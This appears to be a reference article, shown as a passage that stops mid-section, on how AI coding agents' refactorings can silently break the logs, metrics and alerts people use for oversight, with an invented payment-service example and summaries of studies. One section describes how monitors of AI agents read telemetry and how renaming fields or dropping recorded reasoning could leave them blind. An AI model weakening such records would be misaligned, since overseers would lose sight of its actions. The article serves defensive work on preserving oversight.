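# How refactoring by AI agents can break logs, metrics and alerts, and how to catch it

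## What a refactoring preserves and what monitors read

Refactoring means restructuring a program's source code to make it easier to follow, without changing what the program does for its users. A programmer might split a long function in two, give a variable a clearer name, or move repeated code into a shared function. AI coding agents, which are language models that plan, edit and test code with little human help, now refactor too.

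A long-running program, such as the software behind a web shop, also writes messages about what has happened, counts events and times its own steps. These records are the program's telemetry, and the people responsible for the program rely on them to learn whether it works. Most telemetry goes first to other software, which searches the messages, watches the counts and alerts an engineer when a number looks wrong. Here, a monitor is anything or anyone that reads telemetry and judges whether the program is working, including an automatic alert or a person looking at a chart.

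Telemetry code is mixed in with the code that does a program's work, so restructuring the program tends to move the telemetry code too. A refactoring can preserve every result and still change a log message or count that a monitor depends on. The monitor may then raise a false alarm or miss a real failure.

### What counts as behaviour

*Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992), a doctoral thesis on C++ programs, gives an early and strict definition. A program must produce the same outputs from the same inputs before and after the refactoring. Opdyke also pictured a circle drawn around the parts of the program that the refactoring affects. Nothing seen from outside the circle may change, including side effects, which are anything code does besides returning a value, such as writing to a file. Under that wording, a log message counts as behaviour, so a change that rewords one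 is not a refactoring.

Opdyke's checks were narrower. They cover seven properties of a program, most of them about names, types and inheritance (which gives one class of objects the functions of another). A compiler can catch violations of six. The seventh is harder to check, because it requires that references and operations keep their meaning. In Opdyke's example, someone renames a function in a subclass and accidentally gives it the same name as a function the subclass inherits. The program still compiles, but another function that used to call the inherited version now calls the renamed one.

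Opdyke's method does not apply to programs that depend on physical details such as a variable's memory address. If a program does arithmetic on that address, moving the variable can change the program's behaviour. Similarly, a monitor that searches for the exact wording of a message has an implicit dependency, meaning that it relies on something nobody promised to keep.

The definition by inputs and outputs was still in use in 2021, when *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues) restated it in a survey of 28 papers on how to check that a refactoring preserves behaviour. Their methods range from formal techniques to reading the code by hand, and the survey concluded that researchers had studied some kinds of refactoring too little.

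Many programmers know a looser definition from Martin Fowler's book on refactoring. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, described a refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". This doesn't specify who is observing. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* raises the same difficulty about Fowler's phrase "external behavior" and points out that formal definitions of programming languages leave some things out. The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* acknowledges that the definition can be read so strictly that it is impossible to satisfy, because almost any non-trivial change risks altering something observable. For example, making a function run a millisecond faster changes its behavior for anyone who measures its running time precisely enough.

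In practice, programmers treat a program's behaviour as unchanged if the tests pass, and textbooks commonly advise them to test often while they refactor. These are functional tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. AI developers judge coding agents in much the same way. In SWE-bench, a standard benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

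Research on agents has adopted Fowler's phrase as it stands. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines refactoring as improving internal quality "without altering observable behavior" and reports that agents set out to refactor in about a quarter of their Java commits. The study covers how often agents refactor, which operations they choose, why, and how measures such as class size and complexity change, but none of its research questions concern telemetry.

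Functional tests rarely check the wording of log messages, because specifications seldom include it and the tests have nothing to compare it with. Someone who writes a test for a payment function thinks of the customer, and checks that the payment fails when the card is declined.

### What a running service reports

A service is a program that stays running and answers requests from customers or other programs. A busy one handles thousands of requests a minute, too many for its operators to watch individually, so they work from three kinds of telemetry.

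A log is a running list of messages, each with the time at which the service wrote it. One entry might read:

```
2026-12-01 14:03:22 ERROR Payment failed for order 1042
```

A logging statement in the source code writes a message such as "Payment failed for order 1042", filling in the order number each time. The fixed wording with a placeholder for the number, "Payment failed for order N", is the log template. A service can write more messages than anyone could read, so operators often use a log parser, which sorts the messages by template and extracts values such as 1042. Many parsers do this by comparing each message with stored patterns.

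A metric is a number that the service keeps and a monitoring system collects at regular intervals, perhaps every fifteen seconds. The simplest kind is a counter, which only goes up, such as the number of payment requests or failures since the service started. Subtracting one reading from a later one gives the number of events in between. Metrics take up far less storage than logs but hold less detail, so an engineer can see from a metric that thirty payments failed but not which ones.

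A trace follows a single request through several programs. When a customer presses "pay", the request may pass from the shop's website to a payment service and on to a bank. The trace records when each step began and ended, so an engineer can see which steps caused a four-second delay.

An alert rule is a stored query that runs over this telemetry every minute or so and notifies someone when its condition holds, for instance when more than 2% of payments have failed in the last five minutes. For urgent alerts, the system pages an engineer, usually by phone, at any time of day or night.

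Monitors generally find their data by name or wording, such as the name of a counter or the text of a log message. The alert rules and parsers that rely on these are often kept outside the program's source code, in another system's settings, and another team may own them, so an agent editing the payment code may not see them. A search for "Payment failed" will find nothing if every payment went through or if someone reworded the message, so an empty result is hard to interpret.

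### How people oversee AI agents through telemetry

People who write less of their own code depend more on what the running program reports. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the share at 90% in November. Engineers there direct Claude and review its work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it does measure how much code there is to review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

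An automated Claude reviewer already checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran it over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. People would still have had to discover the rest in the running service, through telemetry or customer complaints.

Teams also use telemetry to check that a fix worked. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. A change that stopped counting the errors would have produced the same drop on a chart, though nothing in the account casts doubt on the reported reduction. An engineer who relies on such a chart is therefore also relying on the code that counts the errors.

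The agents themselves also need monitoring, and there can be too many for staff to watch directly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August, and that the company had monitoring systems to detect misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how one such system works. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes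 of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

People come at the end of this chain and see only what software has already selected from records. An investigator can see a tool action, such as a command the agent runs or a file it opens, only if code captures it and passes it on in a form the investigator can read. Engineers or agents can refactor that code like any other. Suppose a refactoring renames the field that holds the command, but an investigator still looks for the old name. The agent works exactly as before, but the investigator finds no commands to examine. This example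 is hypothetical, not an incident that OpenAI reports.

The record's content matters as much as its existence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A change that kept every action in the record but dropped the reasoning could therefore weaken oversight considerably without affecting the agent's work.

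### When oversight survives a change

The following criterion is this reference's own. It compares the version of a program before a change with the version after it, and it has two parts:

- The two versions are functionally equivalent if they return the same results on every input.
- Oversight survives the change if, in addition, every monitor in a named set reaches the same verdict on both versions.

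In symbols, let *R*(*x*) be the results a version returns on input *x*, let *T*(*x*) be the telemetry it emits along the way, and let *M* be the set of monitors. Each monitor *m* turns telemetry into a verdict. Oversight survives if both of these lines hold:

```
R_old(x) = R_new(x)            for every input x
m(T_old(x)) = m(T_new(x))      for every input x and every m in M
```

"Input" here means everything the program receives over a period of time, including replies from other systems. A failure-rate alert, for example, is calculated from hundreds of payments and is meant to catch situations such as a bank that stops answering. A comparison that used only single, successful payments would miss that situation.

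The second line compares verdicts, so the telemetry need not be identical. A monitor reduces a lot of text or many numbers to a short verdict, often just "fine" or "not fine", and many different logs lead to the same verdict. If the only monitor in the set is an alert on two counters, an agent can reword every log message in the program without affecting oversight. A rule requiring identical logs would stop the agent from correcting even a spelling mistake that no monitor reads, and two runs of the same unchanged version would break it because their timestamps differ.

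A refactoring can preserve a program's results without preserving its telemetry, because the two leave the program by separate routes. For example, deleting every logging statement and counter would normally leave the results unchanged. The functional tests would still pass, but the monitors would have no data to read.

Nobody can try every input, so in practice both lines are standards to test against. Opdyke acknowledged a similar limit for refactoring in the narrow sense. For a few operations, some safety conditions are undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can settle them for every program. The named set also leaves any monitor that nobody thought to list unprotected.

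The criterion also flags some welcome changes. If the old version missed certain failures and the new one counts them, the alert will fire in cases where it previously didn't. A reviewer may well want that, but should accept it as a change to the monitoring rather than as a refactoring.

### An invented example: the payment service

The payment service below is an invented example that later sections also use. It takes an order, sends an outside company (the gateway) a request to verify the customer's card, and then sends a second request to charge it. In the Python code, `inc()` adds one to a counter, and the lines under `except` run only when the gateway refuses or fails.

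```python
# Before
def pay(order):
    payment_requests.inc()
    try:
        gateway.verify(order.card)
        gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)
        return "paid"
    except GatewayError:
        log.error("Payment failed for order %s", order.id)
        payment_failures.inc()
        return "declined"
```

Two monitors read its telemetry. An alert rule divides failures by requests over the last five minutes and pages an engineer if the result exceeds 2%. A log parser looks for the template "Payment failed for order N" and collects the order numbers so customer support can contact the people affected.

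A developer asks an agent to tidy up the error handling. The agent moves it into a helper function that any call to the gateway can share, and moves the counting along with it:

```python
# After
def call_gateway(step, order, action):
    payment_requests.inc()
    try:
        action()
        return True
    except GatewayError:
        log.error("Gateway call failed: step=%s order=%s", step, order.id)
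        payment_failures.inc()
        return False

def pay(order):
    if not call_gateway("verify", order,
                        lambda: gateway.verify(order.card)):
        return "declined"
    if not call_gateway("charge", order,
                        lambda: gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)):
        return "declined"
    return "paid"
```

The service has three functional tests. A good card must lead to "paid", a card that fails verification must lead to "declined" without a charge, and a charge that the gateway refuses must lead to "declined". Both versions pass all three. The new code is arguably better, since its log message includes the step that failed.

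Suppose 1,000 customers pay within five minutes and the gateway refuses 30 of the charges. The old version counts 30 failures in 1,000 requests, which is 3%, and the alert fires. In the new version, each payment makes two calls to the gateway and the helper counts both as requests, so it records 30 failures in 2,000 requests. That is 1.5%, and the alert doesn't fire. It won't fire until about 4% of payments fail. The counters have kept their names and continue to rise, so a chart of them looks healthy. The parser finds no lines that match its template, so customer support receives an empty list.

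The two versions are functionally equivalent, but oversight does not survive if the set of monitors includes the alert or the parser. It would survive if the only monitor were a search for any message marked ERROR in the last five minutes, because both versions write one such message for each failed payment.

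## Finding out what depends on a program's logs and metrics

To judge whether a refactoring will break any monitors, a reviewer has to know which monitors exist and what they read. The payment service had only two, but a real service can have far more, written over the years by several teams.

### Hyrum's law

According to Hyrum's law, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promise in the documentation. An interface is the part of a program that other programs use, such as the functions they can call. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who spent five years improving the company's core C++ libraries and saw even the simplest change cause failures in some distant system.

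These dependencies usually build up without anyone deciding on them. For example, a library's documentation may not guarantee any particular speed, but if a function has always returned quickly, programmers come to expect it and write code that works only if the function stays fast. Wright calls all such expectations together the implicit interface. Users often don't notice that they are adding to it, and different users rely on different parts. As the number of users grows, the maintainers can change less without affecting someone.

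Telemetry is especially prone to undocumented dependencies because anyone with access to a log can search it. Someone who needs a count of failed payments today will search for whatever words the message contains.

### An error message frozen by its users

The Go programming language's standard package for web servers, `net/http`, provides a well-documented example. One of its functions limits the size of incoming requests and, when a request is too large, returns an error with the text "http: request body too large". For years, programs had no good way to recognise this error except by its text.

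Users complained about this on Go's issue tracker, where many people post under usernames. staley.dylan (2014), in *net/http*, reported that an application could not properly detect the error. sslavic (2019), in *net/http*, asked for a separate error type, so that programs could check the type instead of comparing messages. Another request, also headed *net/http*, shows the comparison a developer wanted to replace:

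```go
if err.Error() == "http: request body too large" {
```

If the texts match, the program replies that the request was too large. Otherwise it replies with a general "bad request". If a maintainer had reworded the message, the program would still have compiled and run, but it would have sent the wrong reply.

The maintainers accepted the proposal in December 2021, and the new error type arrived in Go 1.19. They kept the old error text, and a comment in the source code of Go's *net/http* gives the reason: "Due to Hyrum's law, this text cannot be changed." The tests added in the same change check the error's type and the size limit it carries, but not its wording. The comment is there to warn any person or agent who later wants to improve the text.

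The same words also end up in logs. In *Is there a way to capture the error by "http.MaxBytesReader"?*, Yan (2025) posted a log line that ended with this text, from a proxy (a server that passes requests on to another server). Yan wanted to block the addresses of clients that kept triggering it. A filter that matched this wording would be a monitor that depended on a sentence another project's programmers wrote for a different purpose.

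### What studies of software libraries have measured

The closest measurements of implicit dependencies come from software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. A breaking change is a change to a library that makes a working program that uses it fail. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and separated two kinds. A syntactic change removes or renames something the program calls, or alters how to call it, and in languages such as Java the compiler usually catches it. A behavioural change leaves the call the same but alters what the code does when it runs. One of the studies classified 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and found that 68.1% were behavioural.

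Library maintainers commonly use semantic versioning to warn clients of breaking changes. A version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. Maintainers raise the first for a major release, which may break clients, and only the second or third for a minor or patch release, which must not. In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) checked 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% complied with these rules. Of the non-major releases, 20.1% contained a breaking change, but the yearly share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

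Those figures cover only binary compatibility, meaning whether an already compiled client can still link to the library. A release could change what a function does or reword every log message and still pass this check.

Researchers have to run code to look for changes in its behaviour. For *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (2024), Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues took 8,086 Java packages whose tests passed, updated the packages' libraries to the latest stable versions, and ran the tests again. Of the 30,548 updates, 2.30% made tests fail because a library behaved differently. Two thirds of these changes came in minor or patch releases, which are not supposed to break existing code.

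The real share is probably higher. Tests don't exercise everything a client uses, and 43.25% of the packages the researchers first considered had no tests. Planted faults give a better idea of how much tests miss, because researchers know each fault is there. For *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) created over a million artificial updates containing simple faults. Hejderup reports in *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?* that the average test suite detected 47% of the faulty updates in libraries the project used directly, and 35% in libraries it used through another library.

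*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that comes closer to telemetry. The researchers planted 158 faults in two Java libraries, each time replacing the whole body of a function so that it returned a default value such as zero. They used only functions that the clients' tests already reached, and those tests caught 89% of the faults. Their tool, GILESI, caught 96% by recording every value that passes between client and library and comparing the recordings from before and after a change.

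One fault that the tests missed was in a client program's error reporting. When the client hits an error, it opens an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub and includes the stack trace, a record of which functions were running at the time. The fault the researchers planted removed the trace from the issue. The test still passed because it checked only part of the issue's text.

GILESI missed seven faults. Some of them changed only what the library wrote or read elsewhere, not the values it returned to the client. Writing a log message is this kind of side effect, so a tool that compares every returned value can still miss a lost message.

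### Which findings apply to telemetry

The percentages describe Java and JavaScript libraries, so they are weak evidence of how often log or metric changes break monitors. The ways these dependencies arise and go unnoticed are more likely to apply to logs and metrics.

Some users ignore warnings. According to Chen and colleagues, about 4.8% of clients in Maven, a Java ecosystem, use functions that a library's maintainers have marked as internal. When those clients update a library, they break almost twice as often as average. A note that a log message may change without notice would probably not stop people from searching for it either.

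Adding a field can also break clients. The review describes a case in which Microsoft's Azure networking service began including a new, undocumented field in its replies, which broke clients that couldn't parse unknown fields. A log parser that expects exactly five fields has the same weakness, so a reviewer should check for new fields as well as missing ones.

The largest difference is in how visible failures are. In the Java updates that Jayasuriya and colleagues studied, 59.35% of the failing tests stopped with an error, such as an unexpected exception, which nobody had to predict and write a check for. Libraries can fail quietly too. Java copies some constants into a client's compiled code, so a client that nobody recompiles may go on retrying three times after the library has raised the number to five. But for a monitor that searches for a phrase, quiet failure is normal, because a search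 that no longer matches simply returns nothing.

This matters most when the monitor is a defence against attackers, because customers don't complain when it fails to block one. Security filters often work by matching log lines. A change to the log lines of OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login software, shows how such filters can stop matching.

### Making an inventory

A list of what monitors read has to start from the monitors. *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (Monce, Couturou and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar approach for Java libraries. The UCov tool lists the ways other programs could use a library, then reads those programs' code and records what each one uses, how and where. Maintainers can compare this record with what their own tests use to find uses the tests don't cover.

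The proposed steps below apply the same idea to telemetry. No trial has yet shown how many dependencies they would find.

1. Collect everything that reads the telemetry automatically: alert rules, dashboards, parser patterns, security filters, scheduled queries and scripts. Many monitoring systems can export their rules and dashboards as text, which makes them searchable. Scripts are harder to find, because they may sit on a single server or in one person's folder. A list of the accounts that have permission to read the logs can help to trace them.

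2. For each monitor, write down the metric names, labels, log fields and phrases it reads. (A label is a tag that divides a metric into groups, such as failures by country.) Record how the monitor uses each item as well, because a search for the word "failed" survives changes that an exact match doesn't. Also record what the monitor assumes, such as "this counter rises once per payment". Some monitors read a number that another stored query has calculated, and in that case the search has to continue to the original signal.

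3. Find the code that emits each item. Searching for a complete message often fails, because the code contains a placeholder where the log contains a value. In the payment service, a search for "Payment failed for order 1042" finds nothing, but "Payment failed for order" finds the logging statement. Programs also assemble some names while they run, and the software that collects telemetry may add a prefix or rename a field. When a text search fails, the team can run the program in a test environment and match its real output against the monitor's pattern. If the pattern still matches nothing, the test may not have triggered the event, another program may emit the signal, or the monitor may already be broken.

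4. Rank the monitors by what would go unnoticed if they failed. This depends on how serious the problem is that a monitor watches for, and on whether anyone would see that the monitor had stopped working. Monitors that are normally silent belong near the top.

The table applies this to the payment service as it was before the agent's change. The weekly report and the dashboard are additions to the example.

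| Rank | Monitor | What it reads | What it assumes | If it stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-rate alert | `payment_failures`, `payment_requests` | Each payment counts as one request | Nobody gets a page, and an outage lasts until customers complain |
| 2 | Customer-support parser | "Payment failed for order N" | One line per failed payment | Support gets an empty list, as on a day without failures |
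| 3 | Weekly error report | Messages marked ERROR | One message per failed payment | The report shows zero, and a reader may ask why |
| 4 | Dashboard of payments per minute | `payment_requests` | Each payment counts as one request | The chart goes blank, and staff probably see it the same day |

With this list, a reviewer can look up every logging statement and counter that a proposed change touches. The reviewer can also use the assumptions column to find the helper function's double counting, which affects both the dashboard and the alert. A search for missing names would find nothing wrong with the agent's metrics. If the team keeps the list next to the source code, an agent can search it before editing.

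An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone adds an alert. Teams that can generate the two columns after the rank from exported rules should do so regularly, so that people only have to maintain the assumptions and the ranking.

### What an inventory misses

People who search logs by hand leave little record of which messages they depend on. An engineer investigating a failure may search for a phrase remembered from the last one. If someone has since reworded the message, the search will miss it, and the engineer may wrongly rule out the true cause. Some log systems keep a search history, which shows the phrases people use most.

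Other teams may receive a copy of the logs and build their own monitors on it, in systems that the program's owners can't see. To find these monitors, the owners have to ask whoever runs the log forwarding where the copies go. When a company sells software that customers run themselves, it can't see the customers' monitors at all. Open-source projects have the same problem. Go's maintainers, for example, have no list of the programs that compare against Go's error text or the log filters that search for it.

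Some monitors don't list the log messages or fields they depend on. A system that learns how many log lines a service normally writes, and raises an alarm when the number changes, contains no phrase to extract, but a refactoring that merges two messages into one could set it off. Similarly, an AI investigator that reads whole records, like those OpenAI uses to watch its agents, may have instructions that list the problems to look for but not the fields it needs to find them. The inventory can at least name these monitors and note that they read everything.

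### Whether anything can still change

Taken literally, Hyrum's law seems to imply that any maintenance will break something, because somebody depends on every behaviour of a program. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (Lam, Dietrich and Pearce, 2020) opens with the programmer Martin Buchholz's remark that "every change is an incompatible change." Even changes that users aren't meant to notice can break something. A refactoring to save memory in version 1.10.1 of jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, introduced a breaking change.

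But the law describes what happens with enough users, and most parts of most programs have few. Chen and colleagues report that, on average, other libraries never use 87% of a Maven library's public methods (functions). Ochoa and colleagues found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the clients they studied, because most clients didn't use the parts that had changed. These figures don't count behavioural changes, but they suggest that much can change without harm.

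Maintainers often can't tell which parts those are. Popular methods in Maven break about as often as unpopular ones. According to the review, a likely explanation is that maintainers don't always know which of their methods are widely used. An inventory provides some of this knowledge, and a team can use it to declare which signals it will keep stable and which may change. Formal stability levels for logs and metrics serve the same purpose.

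Protecting everything instead would also have a drawback. Lam and colleagues warn that if a tool for calculating version numbers automatically raises too many false alarms, developers will eventually ignore the real ones too. A reviewer who had to approve every reworded debugging message would probably also start to ignore real problems.

A declared set can also be small. Go's maintainers replaced the error that produced their message with a new type, and ruled out changes only to the message text, which callers compared.

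The set will be incomplete at first, and testing has to find some of the missing signals. A team can cause the same failure in the old and new versions and compare what the monitors report. When a test or an incident reveals an unlisted dependency, the team can either change the monitor or add the signal to the set. The maintainers of fontconfig, a library that helps programs choose fonts, chose the equivalent of the second option after a new version rejected empty file names and broke the display of fonts in Firefox. The documentation had never specified whether empty names were allowed, so the maintainers amended it to permit them and changed the code to match.

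## What AI agents change when they refactor

An inventory shows which logs and metrics monitors read, but a reviewer also needs to know which edits are likely to affect them. Nobody appears to have published data on how often refactoring by AI agents breaks an alert, a log parser or a dashboard. However, researchers have measured which refactorings agents perform, how often agents' changes break other code, how agents handle logging statements, and whether failures show up in the telemetry agents write.

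Three of the four main studies draw on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. A pull request proposes a change to a project and contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits. The three samples probably overlap. They all come from public projects that had already adopted agents, and companies' private code may differ.

### The commonest refactorings

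Horikawa and colleagues ran a detection tool on 14,998 Java commits that AI agents made in 1,613 projects, and found 51,412 refactorings. The tool compares the structure of the code before and after each commit and can detect 103 kinds of refactoring.

In 26.1% of the commits, the tool found a refactoring and the commit message matched a list of phrases that developers use when they refactor. The other commits contained 36.6% of all the refactorings, mixed in with new features and bug fixes. Their messages didn't match the list, even though it includes words as general as "add", "fix" and "change", so a reviewer reading them would have had very little warning. A team that checked telemetry only in changes labelled as refactoring would miss at least a third of what agents restructure.

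Among commits with a matching message, agents most often renamed a variable (7.6% of their refactorings, compared with 3.3% of people's) or changed a variable's type (6.8%, compared with 7.7%). Overall, agents and people refactored in similar ways. About half of each group's refactorings changed only the outward form of a class, function or field, such as its name or parameters. This similarity is one reason to take evidence about human-written changes seriously where there is none about agents.

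The study counts refactorings without checking whether they were correct. It also mostly describes one product, because OpenAI's Codex wrote 89.3% of the commits and Claude Code only 0.6%.

### How a refactoring reaches telemetry

An agent can change a program's logs without editing a logging statement. In Java, a logging statement sends its message through a named object called a logger. *Architecture*, part of the manual for the Java logging library Logback, recommends naming each logger after the class that contains it. Apache Log4j, another Java logging library, can do this automatically. A class's full name includes its package, which is roughly the folder it sits in, so if an agent moves the class to another package, the logger's name changes too.

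Teams attach settings to these names. Suppose the payment service were a Java program with these two settings:

```
com.shop.payments    level INFO    writes to payments.log
root                 level WARN    writes to general.log
```

A logger discards messages less serious than its level. Logback's levels, from least to most serious, are TRACE, DEBUG, INFO, WARN and ERROR. A logger with no level of its own inherits the level of its nearest ancestor in the name hierarchy. By default, its messages also go to the destinations of all its ancestors.

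At first the class is `com.shop.payments.PaymentService`, so its logger follows the first setting. It keeps messages at INFO and above, and writes them to both files. An agent then moves the class to `com.shop.core`. The logger now has only the root as an ancestor, with two effects:

- The logger discards "Payment succeeded", an INFO message, because the root's level is WARN.
- "Payment failed for order 1042", an ERROR message, still reaches `general.log` but no longer reaches `payments.log`.

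If the customer-support parser reads `payments.log`, it finds nothing. The wording of every logging statement is unchanged, and a reviewer sees only a moved file and updated references to it.

Moving a class can also send its log messages to the wrong place. Logback lets a team stop messages from travelling up the logger hierarchy, and its manual gives the example of a `security` logger that writes only to its own destination. If an agent moved a class out of the `security` package, the class's messages would go to the general log instead, where more people might be able to read them.

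Extracting a method, which means moving part of a function into a new function, can change how an error-tracking service groups errors. Sentry's *Issue Grouping* explains that Sentry groups errors into issues mainly by comparing their stack traces. For each level of the trace, it can use the module name, the file name and the text of the source line. An extracted method adds a level, which changes the grouping, so an old error may appear as a new issue. An alert on new issues could then fire for a problem the team already knows about, while an alert on the old issue's count could stop firing. Sentry also uses a language model to merge a new issue into an existing one if the two are similar enough, which may prevent this duplication.

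The table lists the most common refactorings and their possible effects. The percentages, from Horikawa and colleagues, are each operation's share of agents' refactorings in commits with a matching message. They don't measure how often telemetry changes, since most renamed variables never appear in a log.

| Refactoring | Share | What can change in the telemetry | What could stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
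| Rename a variable | 7.6% | Usually nothing, but in Python `f"{total=}"` prints the variable's name as well as its value | A parser that looks for `total=` |
| Change a variable's type | 6.8% | The printed value: `30` may become `30.0`, or `PT30S` if a number of seconds becomes a Java `Duration` | A parser that expects a whole number |
| Move a class | 5.3% | The logger's name, and with it the level and destination | A filter on the logger's name, or anything that reads the old log file |
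| Rename an attribute (a field of a class) | 5.3% | A field name, if the program logs whole objects | A query for the old field name |
| Rename a method | 4.3% | The method's name in stack traces, and the names of trace steps that a tool takes from methods | A chart of how long one step takes |
| Extract a method | 3.0% | The depth of the stack trace, and how often a counter rises if the counting moves too | Error grouping, or a failure-rate alert |

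Renaming a class has the same effect on its logger as moving it. Five commits contained 32% of all the class moves the study found, so a single pull request can rename many loggers at once. The reviewer should compare the old logger names with the logging settings before accepting the pull request.

### Refactorings that change results

Agents also make ordinary mistakes that change what a program does. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) tested six language models using differential fuzzing, which runs two versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares what they return. All six models produced refactorings that changed the results, despite instructions to avoid unsafe rewriting. They had more trouble with whole programs than with single functions. The test did not check telemetry.

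An outage in 2025 shows what can happen when such a mistake reaches a running system. According to Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, a language model was refactoring some code and moved a section from one file to another. In the process it changed the word `break` to `continue`. In a loop, `break` stops the repetition and `continue` starts the next round. This invented loop shows the difference:

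```python
while True:
    record = read_next()
    if record is None:
        log.error("Could not read record")
        break        # the faulty version would have: continue
    process(record)
```

With `break`, the program logs the error and leaves the loop. With `continue`, it tries again immediately, and if the problem persists it logs the same error forever. In the real case, the endless loop crashed the system.

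The crash exposed the mistake. If the model had kept `break` and removed the logging statement instead, the program would have kept working, and the next read error would have stopped the loop without logging a message. An engineer might have discovered this only when looking for the message during a later failure. Incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how often refactoring damages telemetry, because the damage may never cause an incident of its own.

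### Changes that break other code

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes in Python projects. They kept only pull requests whose stated purpose was likely to affect the program's structure (4,798 of 7,191 by agents and 1,026 of 1,402 by people), then examined each changed file separately.

Overall, the researchers found potential breaking changes less often in agents' file changes (3.45%) than in people's (7.40%). At least one appeared in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.18% of people's. People's pull requests had more chances to include one because they contained about 36 relevant file changes each, compared with about five for agents.

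For refactoring, the order was reversed:

| Purpose of the change | Agents: file changes with a potential break | People: file changes with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Better performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The percentages depend on what counts as breaking. The detection tool checks for 17 patterns in a program's public interface, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the detections by hand, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. But the tool doesn't determine whether any other program used the function, and it may count a deliberate renaming in which the agent updated every caller, so 6.72% isn't the rate at which agents' refactorings cause failures.

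A change to telemetry would count only in special cases, such as when an agent deletes a public function that other modules call to write their logs. Neither a reworded log message nor a counter that rises twice as often matches a pattern of this kind. The agent's change to the payment service would almost certainly pass, because `pay(order)` kept its name and parameter.

The study gives reviewers a reason to be more cautious with an agent's refactoring than with its new features. An agent that changes function signatures more often than a person would may also be less careful with log messages, but nobody has tested this.

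### How often agents change logging statements

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examines telemetry more directly, by counting changes to logging statements. It compares 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same 81 projects, written in Python, Java, JavaScript or TypeScript. The researchers searched for calls to common logging functions, but not for metrics. A hand check of 380 changes showed that the search found 94% of the logging statements. Nobody had changed any logging in four of the projects, which left 77 for the comparison.

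Agents changed logging in 20.7% of their pull requests, compared with 23.4% for people. They did so less often than people in 45 of the 77 projects and more often in 29. In a typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often than people did.

These figures cover all kinds of tasks, not only refactoring, and count added, modified and removed logging statements together. They suggest that a reviewer will see logging changes in about one in five of an agent's pull requests, but they don't show how often an agent rewords an existing message, which is the change most likely to break a parser.

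The lower rate can help some monitors and hurt others. Leaving existing messages alone protects the parsers that read them. But when agents add new code without logging, failures in that code go unrecorded, so alerts can't count them.

In projects where both groups had changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines of code, mostly because their pull requests were small. In changes of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups were almost equal, at 1.64 and 1.59 per 1,000 lines.

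Agents and people wrote log messages of similar length and logged errors in similar places. They differed more in how they logged routine events. People used the INFO level more than agents in about a quarter of the projects, and logged more inside loops in about a third. The researchers suggest that part of the gap comes from messages confirming success, such as "operation completed", which people write more often. Some monitors depend on these messages. For example, if an alert fires when "backup completed" hasn't appeared by 6 a.m., any new backup code an agent writes would need to log that message.

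### Whether agents follow logging instructions

Teams can tell their agents how to handle logs, but Ouatiti and colleagues found such instructions for few of the pull requests they could check. They looked in the issue that described the task and in project files that give agents standing instructions. At least one of these was available for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, and 61 of those (4.7%) came with an instruction about logging.

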